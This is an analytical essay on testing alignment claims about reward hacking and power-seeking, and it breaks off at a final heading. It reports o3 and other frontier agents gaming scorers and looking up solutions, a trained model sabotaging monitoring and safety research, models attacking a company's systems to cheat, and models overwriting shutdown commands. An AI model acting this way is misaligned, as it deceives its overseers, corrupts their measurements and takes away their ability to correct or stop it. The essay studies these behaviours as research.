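As of December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, applied from a horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025, gives less than two hours. Without feedback, AI 2027's constant doubling time gives about five hours and its accelerating curve about twelve. Progress has clearly beaten the long-run trend, but "often" is too vague to show which of the AI 2027 projections is closer. The scenario's superhuman coder does not appear until March 2027, so that prediction can't be scored yet.

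### Whether any alignment claim is robust

Five of titotal's six curves reach superhuman coding by 2035, but their agreement may not make the result robust. As titotal points out, most of them assume that current trends will continue, that superhuman coding is achievable soon and that time horizons are a good measure of progress. If one of these assumptions is false, the curves may all be wrong.

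The best candidate for a general alignment claim is that strong optimizers exploit proxies. A statistical model of selection, a neural network trained on a flawed reward and a school that teaches to the test have little in common except that each involves optimizing for high scores on an imperfect measure. Even so, in some proxy models, searching harder does damage only if very large errors are common enough.

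The claim that agents seek resources has weaker support of this kind. The power-seeking theorems and the verbal arguments differ in many details, but both usually assume an agent that pursues its goals consistently over many steps. Their agreement supports the conclusion that such an agent would tend to seek resources, but it can't show that training will produce one, which is much of what critics dispute. Many of the experiments on the claim about selected traits use similar networks and training methods, so their results may depend on those methods.

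Agreement among models is stronger evidence when the models are independent. Suppose a model gives a certain result with probability 0.9 if the core assumptions imply it, and 0.5 if they don't. If three independent models all give the result, the odds that the core assumptions imply it rise by a factor of 1.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 5.8. If the three share a simplification that makes them always agree, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.8, the same as for one model.

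Researchers can look for such a simplification by changing what the models have in common. For the resource claim, they could replace the ideal agent with one that makes mistakes, plans only a few steps ahead or has goals that change during the task, and see whether it still seeks resources.

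## Worked case: strong optimizers exploit proxies

The claim about proxies is a form of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This leaves open how bad the measure becomes, so the law has at least three versions, which rule out different things:

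| Version | What happens as the search for high scores gets stronger | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | The chosen options are worth less than their scores suggest | Scores that stay accurate for the chosen options |
| Stall | True value stops rising while the score keeps going up | True value that keeps rising with the score |
| Reversal | True value falls while the score keeps going up | True value that keeps rising or levels off |

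Suppose a school drills its pupils on past exam papers. Their marks may overstate what they have learned (gap). Their marks may keep rising after their learning has levelled off (stall). They may also learn less than before, because drilling has replaced teaching (reversal).

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the reversal. Anyone who predicts a reversal should say what the fall is measured from, because true value can drop below its peak and still be higher than before the search began. Laidlaw and colleagues use the stricter comparison, against the starting point, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They count a measure as a proxy only if it correlates with the true goal in the behaviour of some existing system. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition of a hackable proxy as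 one whose best-scoring behaviour has less true value than the existing system's behaviour.

### When random error does harm

The simplest model of a proxy adds random error to the true value. Let U = V + X, where U is an option's score, V its true value and X the error, independent of V. If V and X both follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected true value of an option with score u is

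E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u/2

On average, half of a high score is luck, which leaves a gap between score and value. Expected value still rises with the score, without stalling or reversing, so selecting harder helps, but expected value rises only half as much as the score.

The result changes if very large errors are more common. Suppose that the error exceeds x with probability 1/x<sup>3</sup> for every x above 1. This error has a variance of 0.75, so it varies less overall than the normal error does, but it occasionally takes enormous values. The table gives the average true value of the options with the highest scores:

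| Options selected | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.75 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.31 |
| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

The two proxies work about equally well under mild selection, but the heavy-tailed one becomes almost useless under strong selection, because nearly every option with an extreme score got it from an extreme error. Options scoring above a high cutoff t have an average true value of about 3/t, which shrinks towards zero as t rises. Someone who tested this proxy only on the top 10% of options would not see the problem.

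*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the selected options falls back to the average of all options as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit. Heavy-tailed error can therefore make expected true value fall after it peaks, but in this model the expected outcome is never worse than choosing at random.

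Developers often try to keep the search mild by penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how far a trained model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not help if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. If the proxy overrates an answer by 1,000 points, a model that gives that answer once in a thousand times raises its average score by about one point and hardly increases the divergence. If the errors are light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small gain in score.

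They also tested two reward models, networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. The scores looked mostly light-tailed on both random text and text written by a language model. A search for extreme inputs found none with rewards high enough to cause the problem. This suggests the errors were light-tailed too, at least in those two models. But the reassuring theorem depends on independence, which the researchers think fails in practice.

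### What the theorems on proxies assume

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimize. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks one policy, or way of behaving, above another that the true reward ranks higher. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, because it sometimes ranks a better result equal to a worse one but never ranks the worse one higher.

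This safe proxy exists because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may also involve chance, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. To see why, suppose the same policies are best and worst on both measures, but a third policy scores 60% of the way up from worst to best on the proxy and only 40% on the true reward. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the best and worst policies scores 50% on both. The third policy therefore scores higher than the coin toss on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

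The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current ones. The paper proves that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite list of policies in which at least two behave differently. The theorem also doesn't show which policies training will find, and the paper notes that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. It describes experiments in which Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The theorem makes a guarantee of safety very hard to obtain, but it predicts none of the three versions.

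*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) does predict a reversal, under stronger assumptions. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and the proxy includes only some of them. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, and overall value is the sum of the four. Because space and attention are limited, the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100.

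Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and variety and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement first raises the total to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. If it continues until variety and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each, but the total falls to 14.1, lower than at the start.

The theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push total value below any given level. The optimizer must keep going until the proxy score is as high as it can be. Raising some attributes without limit must eventually require lowering others, at a loss that outweighs the gain. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. The result does not hold if the system can keep the omitted attributes constant. People can also secure improvements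 by repeatedly updating the proxy, provided that the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to react.

### The experiment that measured a reversal

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They then used its judgments on about 90,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies.

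They then searched for answers that scored well on a proxy. One method, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. The researchers measured the distance from the original model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. True quality, R, followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

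reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. True quality rises and then falls. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> for reinforcement learning. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. Quality returns to its starting level only at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion. With these numbers, best-of-n can easily go past the peak, but it can't in practice go far enough for quality to fall below where it started.

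The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it at 60,000 and found that it still fitted. They could also predict the height of the peak for proxies of different sizes. In Rosenberg's terms this is an improvement, because a vague expectation became a numerical one, although only within one experimental setup.

The fall also rules out the simplest explanation, that independent normal noise was the only problem. With only that noise, true quality would have kept rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think the search mostly moved towards answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers may have been better in the training data, so the proxy rewards length even after more length has stopped helping.

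Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage, and making the language model five times larger did not increase it. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true quality at almost the same distance, with a similar gap between proxy score and true quality. More search against the same proxy eventually did harm, so these results support the claim if "strong" means more search, but not if it means a larger model. The paper tested only two language model sizes, both tiny by today's standards, and warned that its curves might break down once models could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

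Later work has extended the result to newer training methods that skip the separate reward model and learn directly from people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with another model's judgments standing in for true quality. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of a good answer and one written to exploit the scorer. Each model scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of cases on average, but one did so in only 21% of cases when expressions of uncertainty were removed from the bad answer. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones, so the benefit of size that Gao and colleagues found within one family of models does not always hold between families.

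### Reward hacking in frontier models

The most capable AI systems now do much of their work as agents, often on programming tasks that another program scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 cheated on such tasks. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory and interfered with the timer. In another run, it redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

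How often the model hacked depended heavily on the test. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the whole scoring program. On one task it hacked in every run. METR also varied the instructions on a task where o3 planned to hack in 80% of 20 runs. The rate was 70% when o3 was told not to reward hack and 95% when it was told to use the intended methods, but with so few runs, these differences may be due to chance. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its hacks matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time, so a failure to understand the task can't explain that case.

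These scores were not o3's reward, since o3 was not trained on METR's tests. METR takes the behaviour as a sign that o3 had learned to cheat during training, where cheating did earn reward.

The newest large comparison comes from Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, who work at the data company Scale AI. They examined 3,810 runs that had passed a test, using language models as judges. They counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately used a shortcut that affected its grade. On SWEBench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the share of passed tasks with a violation was:

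| Developer | Model | Violations | Tasks compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 24% | 49 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 73% | 49 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 11% | 36 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 2% | 104 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 104 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 96 |

In most of these violations, agents looked up the official solution in the project's stored history. The later drop is only partly due to Fable 5.1 passing fewer tasks, since Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. But Luo and colleagues don't credit the drop to better alignment, because the agents did not all have the same access to the history or the internet. The rates were mostly much lower on the other sets of tasks.

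Comparisons across models therefore give no simple answer about whether more capable models hack more. Rogero (2026) calls the results mixed in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. The software company Cursor found that more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On the test ImpossibleBench, more capable models also generally hacked more, except for Claude models, but on SpecBench they hacked less. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling hacking rates from different tests, because the tests differ in what they count and in how easily a model can cheat.

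A better comparison is between closely related models that were trained differently. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that DeepSeek-V3, a related model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. This fits the claim that more search against a score produces more exploitation, though the comparison covers only one pair of models from one developer.

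Task difficulty also affects hacking. Rogero reports Thaman's finding that models that behave well on standard tasks may start to hack on harder versions. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR found cheating in 16% of the successful runs on its hardest tasks. Hard tasks take more effort to solve honestly, so a shortcut saves more effort.

### Cases where fixes worked

Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks by removing the shortcut. On one, they deleted the official solution from the project's history, and agents then solved the task honestly. On another, three models had downloaded a finished description of a robot instead of working it out themselves, as the task required. After the researchers blocked internet access, only one of nine new attempts succeeded, and it was honest.

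The remaining repair failed at first. It blocked the recorded exploit, but in one of seven new attempts an agent found another copy of the hidden test. After that copy was removed, later attempts revealed no remaining gap. The researchers conclude that fixing a flaw requires letting agents try again, because blocking one route may leave others open.

Instructions seem to work better than they did with o3, but not reliably. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models hacked programming problems that have no honest solution. Mythos Preview did so in 37.5% of cases without special instructions and in 20% when told not to. The older Opus 4.6 did so in 45% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, the same kind of instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose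 from 24% to 31.6%.

Another fix targets the side effects of hacking. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a model that learned to hack its rewards during training. As Rogero summarizes the study, the model also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The researchers had more success with "inoculation prompting", in which they told the model during training that reward hacking was allowed, so that hacking no longer meant disobeying instructions. This reduces the other bad behaviour but doesn't make the proxy more accurate, and later research has found gaps in the protection.

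### A version that can fail

The gap is the best-supported version. It follows from almost any error in a score that is independent of true value, which also makes it unsurprising. The reversal is more informative, and experiments support it under certain conditions. In the four-part form, it might read:

- Mechanism: a search favours options that the proxy overrates, and a stronger search finds more of them.
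- Conditions: the proxy stays the same, the search can reach a flaw in it, and using the flaw raises the score more cheaply than honest work does.
- Kind of outcome: true value peaks and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising.
- Exclusions: under these conditions, true value keeps rising with the proxy score up to a limit on the search that the forecaster sets in advance.

Without that limit, a defender could always reply that the search hadn't been strong enough. Popper's objection about favourable conditions also applies, unless there is evidence other than the hacking itself that a flaw was within reach. Researchers can provide that evidence by planting a flaw themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) did this in 21 text-based games and counted how often models exploited the flaws.

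"Stronger" should mean more search against the same proxy, such as more samples or more training steps. The evidence for the claim in this sense comes from Gao and colleagues' curves and, less directly, from the DeepSeek models. If "stronger" means a more capable model, the evidence is mixed. Capable models can find more flaws in the proxy, but they can also do more of the work honestly, and their developers may have trained them not to cheat.

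The claim would lose support if researchers repeatedly trained a system for longer against a fixed proxy with a known flaw and true quality rose as fast as the score. It would also lose support if systems trained much harder on a flawed score exploited it no more often than lightly trained versions of the same systems. GPT-6 Astra committed no violations in 96 tasks, which is consistent with a true rate of at most about 4%. This result counts against the broad claim that every more capable model hacks more. It is only weak evidence against the conditional claim, because Luo and colleagues did not keep access to the flaw constant and OpenAI may have changed what it rewarded in training. Running GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with identical access to the project history would settle the first doubt.

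Even a well-supported reversal doesn't predict which flaw a system will exploit. In early 2026 several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. Rogero reports that OpenAI attributed this to a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, which had given higher scores to answers with such creatures in them. Nobody could have predicted this particular habit from Goodhart's law. Past behaviour is also a limited guide, since *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that a model's rate of hacking in one setting did not predict its rate in another.

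Timing is somewhat easier to predict for a system that is already in training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes tests for early signs that a model has learned to exploit its reward. These signs appeared about 40 training steps before hacking became frequent, and improved forecasts even when researchers already knew the current hacking rate. The tests can't predict the timing for a model whose training hasn't begun.

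The claim also doesn't specify how much harm will follow. The omitted-attributes theorem allows unlimited losses, whereas in the noise model the result is never worse than a random choice. METR described the cheating it saw in 2025 as relatively benign, because it was easy to notice. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test. Both cases fit the pattern, but the harm differed because of what the systems could reach.

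## Worked case: agents seek resources

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed that AI systems would have "basic drives" whatever their goals. Crawford (2023) traces the idea from Omohundro to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of "instrumental goals" in 2012. An instrumental goal is one an agent has because it helps achieve another goal. For example, an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could work faster with more computers, and it can't continue after somebody switches it off. Bostrom's 2014 list of instrumental goals consists of survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later authors often group these under "power".

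Bostrom argues that some things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference from usefulness to behaviour. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many aims, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

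Only the claim about behaviour can fail a test, and a testable version has to settle three things that Bostrom left open:

- Agents: systems that plan several steps ahead and choose whatever best serves their goals.
- Goals: a wide variety, none of which values resources or survival for its own sake.
- Behaviour: the agents accept some cost to gain resources or avoid shutdown, and do so more often when this would help with their goals.

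### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about part of the thesis. A simplified version of Pac-Man shows how it works. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose we don't know what the player wants, so we draw a reward for each ending independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the three endings is then equally likely to be the best, and two of them are on the right, so going right is best two times in three.

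Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show the same thing by listing every way to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

The general theorem doesn't require rewards to be drawn independently. For any assignment of rewards to states, we can list every way to shuffle the rewards among the states. If the options on the right include a copy of those on the left, going right is best in at least as many of the shuffled versions as going left. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so staying on is best in most versions.

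Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average reward that an agent could get from there across many possible goals:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the total reward an optimal agent earns from s onwards, R(s) is the reward in s, and E is the average over goals. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two such permanent states has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two draws averages 2/3.

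This definition of power does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. In one of the paper's examples, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the alternative leads to one with 2/3, but the first move is best for only a third of goals and is a detour for the rest. Foresight also matters, because if γ is 0, the agent cares only about its next reward and having more options later makes no difference.

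The theorem assumes an agent that acts optimally and sees everything relevant in a world with finitely many states. It also counts every shuffled reward equally, although Turner and colleagues note that developers usually try to choose a good one. They caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, and they only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources to the detriment of others. The theorem is about keeping options open, so it supports the claim about shutdown more directly than the claim about resources.

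Turner later added a more basic warning that training a system on a reward does not necessarily make it try to maximize that reward. Turner has also called the focus on optimal agents a misleading way to think about alignment.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality and considered any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and makes a choice. A procedure is "retargetable" if, whenever a setting leads it to choose death, some shuffled version of that setting leads it to choose survival. If each such setting has n different shuffled versions that lead to survival, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

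This covers some very simple procedures. One takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, so it survives for five settings out of six. Another ignores the rewards and picks one of the three Pac-Man endings at random, so it survives two times in three, as often as the optimal player. A survival rate of two thirds is therefore no evidence that a system has goals. We learn more from whether the system will give up reward to survive, because a random picker's choices don't depend on how much reward it gives up.

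Retargeting also requires a competent agent. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. An older learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so no change of reward could direct it to anything beyond that room. Algorithms that explore better can be directed to many more outcomes. They therefore speculate that more capable training methods will produce stronger tendencies to seek power. They also list cases in which their results give no cause for concern, such as an AI that shares human interests or one whose choices nobody can retarget.

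In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask how much of the theorem still holds after training has ruled out some goals. They consider all goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. For example, in the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fit both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end instead of going to the coin.

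Suppose such an agent faces a shutdown in a situation unlike any in training. Say its goal gives 5 points for shutdown, which it can collect only once, and 1 point for each step it spends in a certain room. If γ is 0.75, staying in the room forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 points, so the agent prefers shutdown. If the two rewards are swapped, the room is worth 20 points and shutdown 1, so the agent avoids shutdown. Neither state appeared in training, so the swapped goal fits the training just as well as the original.

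If there are n such rooms, every goal that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that favour staying on. So at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour staying on, or 90% if there are nine rooms.

Krakovna and Kramar state their assumptions explicitly. The agent must learn a goal, which the next case discusses, and training must pick that goal at random from those that fit. The agent must also give enough weight to later rewards and be unable to get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The proof relies heavily on the last assumption, because it means training has taught the agent nothing about the states it now has to choose between. If developers include shutdowns in training, the rewards for them can no longer be swapped freely, and the proof doesn't apply.

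### Do random goals favour power?

Gallow granted Bostrom the assumption that a superintelligent agent's desires are random and asked what such an agent would probably do. The final paper, *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that the agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later.

To see the bias against chance, suppose an agent can have A, have B or toss a coin between them. Whatever the agent wants, the coin toss is never better than both sure options. The bias towards having more choices later arises because more of the possible plans begin with a step that opens up more choices. An agent with randomly chosen desires is therefore more likely to favour one of those plans.

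In a draft paper, Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. An agent that wants only to bring its owner a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by hoarding resources. One reader objected that the draft's simplest models leave out the chance to get into a better position for later, which is what the thesis is about. In reply to comments, Gallow accepted that more plans involve seeking power, but said that such plans also leave more to chance and that he did not know which bias would be stronger.

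Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more general difficulty that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) offers the most careful partial defence. It measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. Suppose one position lets an agent do everything another does, and more. An agent with random goals that maximizes expected utility (the average value of outcomes, weighted by their probability) is then more likely to choose the first position. If that position extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose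 it.

Survival nearly meets the weaker condition, since a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power may meet the stronger condition if they help with every goal, though Tarsney admits that this takes much idealization.

These results also imply that agents may risk their present position to gain power. Suppose an agent's present position is worth 0.5 to it, a more powerful position is worth 0.8, and a failed attempt to reach that position is worth 0. The agent should try if the risk of failure is below 37.5%.

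Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can then cover every case. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two abilities:

| Ability | Chance of success if only one outcome is good | Chance of success if only one outcome is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely | 11% | 100% |
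| Make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others | 25% | 92% |

An agent that is hard to please should choose the ability to favour one outcome, while one that is easy to please should choose the ability to rule one out. Unless we know which kind of agent it is, we can't say which ability gives it more power in a sense that predicts its choice.

The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent can get nearly absolute power, because it could then bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting such power than about agents in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and nobody can control everything. The prediction is therefore strongest in a situation that researchers can't safely create to test it.

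### How much power, and at whose expense

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if agents do tend to seek power, that would not be enough to predict catastrophe. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

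One agent can gain power without leaving others with less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would all accept anyone's suggestion. Each has complete power over the order without reducing the others' power. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open how often this would lead an AI to disempower people.

Thorstad also objects to the counting behind the theorems. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the Pac-Man example had ten dream states instead of one death, shuffled rewards would favour Dreamland by ten to two. Either engineers can solve the problem by adding dream states, or sensible agents will value all these states alike and we can learn little from counting them.

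A defender could answer that only differences in the outside world should count. An agent in Dreamland can't affect anything outside, so all its dream states count as one outcome. This restores the bias against shutdown, but it assumes that agents care about the outside world, so the thesis no longer holds for every possible goal.

Thorstad's other objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. Suppose somebody values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers turns this person into a robber, but that doesn't mean they could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of wicked shuffled versions without making wickedness any more likely. This is a strong objection to treating the theorems' proportions as probabilities. It also applies to Krakovna and Kramar, because they assume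 that training picks at random among the goals that fit.

Thorstad is less convincing about language models. When asked how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible, GPT-4o refused to give people tumours for research, which Thorstad takes as a sign that such models understand the limits of an instruction. But a model can understand those limits and still break them, as o3 did when it cheated on METR's tests.

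### Tests on language models

Most of the experiments concern shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) surveys several of them. In questionnaires from 2023, Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often expressed a preference for keeping their goals, and models with more training on human feedback for avoiding shutdown. These are only stated preferences, so later researchers built tests in which models could act.

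In the best-known test, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, models worked through a series of maths problems and had to shut themselves down partway. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reports that they sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. *Existential Indifference* (2026) gives the highest rate as 97% despite instructions not to interfere. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that rates varied a lot between developers and that xAI's Grok 4 resisted most. It concludes that the behaviour depends on how developers train a model and is not inherent in language models.

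The models in this test were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and these instructions conflicted. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models treated finishing the problems as their main job. When the instructions clearly gave priority to allowing shutdown, the models they tested stopped resisting. This is good evidence that those models had no strong wish to survive for its own sake. It doesn't settle the question for every model, and telling a model not to interfere, as Palisade did, may still leave it unclear which instruction comes first.

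The explanation from unclear instructions is partly compatible with Bostrom's thesis. Bostrom argues that agents avoid shutdown because it would stop them from reaching their goals, and a model that disables a shutdown to finish its maths problems fits that description. But the thesis is worrying mainly because the tendency is supposed to be hard to remove, and here one clear sentence removed it. A better test would vary whether staying on helps the model complete its task. If the model resists shutdown only while the task is unfinished, it is probably doing so in order to finish. If it resists as often when nothing remains to be done, the cause is more likely a habit from training.

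*Existential Indifference* describes another design, the TBSP benchmark, in which a model decides whether new software should replace old software, once as the old software and once as the replacement. Researchers infer a bias if the model invents drawbacks to switching when it would be replaced but dismisses equal drawbacks when it would be the replacement. Since only the role changes, a general preference for caution can't explain the difference. The model might still be imitating how people in its training data argue for their jobs.

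*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* also mentions work by Potter and colleagues (2026) on models that act to preserve another model. Saving another system doesn't help a model survive, so the usual argument explains this behavior only if the other system is useful to the model's goals. In the paper's own experiment, a small model had to choose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper warns that choosing KEEP does not show that the model has a motive to survive.

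The experiments show that some models resist shutdown under some instructions, but not that they do so for the reason Bostrom gave. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) judges that the empirical argument for catastrophic difficulties with shutdown needs much more evidence. It also notes that survival may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is more confident that researchers have proved or measured power-seeking where they currently can, in idealized agents and small simulated worlds. But it accepts that nobody yet knows whether the most capable trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.

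### What the thesis rules out

For one agent with unknown goals, the thesis rules out almost nothing. If the agent accepts shutdown, it may have one of the goals that favour shutdown. If it resists, the thesis gains little support, because a system that chose by tossing a coin would resist half the time. Tarsney's strongest result does rule something out for a single agent. If the agent maximizes expected utility, it should almost never turn down an option that extends its range in every direction, though few real options do that.

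If we know the agent's goal, we can predict more. An agent whose only goal is to finish a long calculation should take more computers if it can have them for free. If it repeatedly declines them, either the thesis is wrong about it or it is not the kind of agent the thesis describes. The second explanation is an excuse unless researchers have other evidence of how well the agent plans.

A population can contradict the thesis more easily. Suppose 100 agents have independently drawn goals and face the Pac-Man choice. We would expect about 67 to choose survival, and the chance that 50 or fewer do so is below one in a thousand. Such a result would show that these agents don't choose well or that their goals are not distributed as the theorem assumes. It would not refute the theorem, which is a mathematical result.

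Real AI systems are a poor sample for this purpose, because even models from different developers learn from much of the same text. Developers also choose how to train them. If every leading model accepted shutdown, developers may have trained away the tendency to resist, which the thesis allows. A defender who says this should specify how much training it takes, and should expect similar models without that training to resist more.

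If "tends to" means a frequency, nobody can yet state the rate, because nobody knows the distribution of goals in future AI systems. If it means a motive that other motives can outweigh, the thesis is easier to test now. Researchers could give agents many different tasks and offer to sell them extra computing power at a low price. The extra power would speed up half the tasks and be useless for the rest. The thesis predicts that agents will buy it more often when it helps, and that they will buy less as the price rises. It would fail for these agents if they understood the offer and bought equally often for both kinds of task. If they bought more when it helped, the result would support the mechanism, but buying a useful tool at a fair price is very different from disempowering people to get it.

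## Worked case: what training selects for

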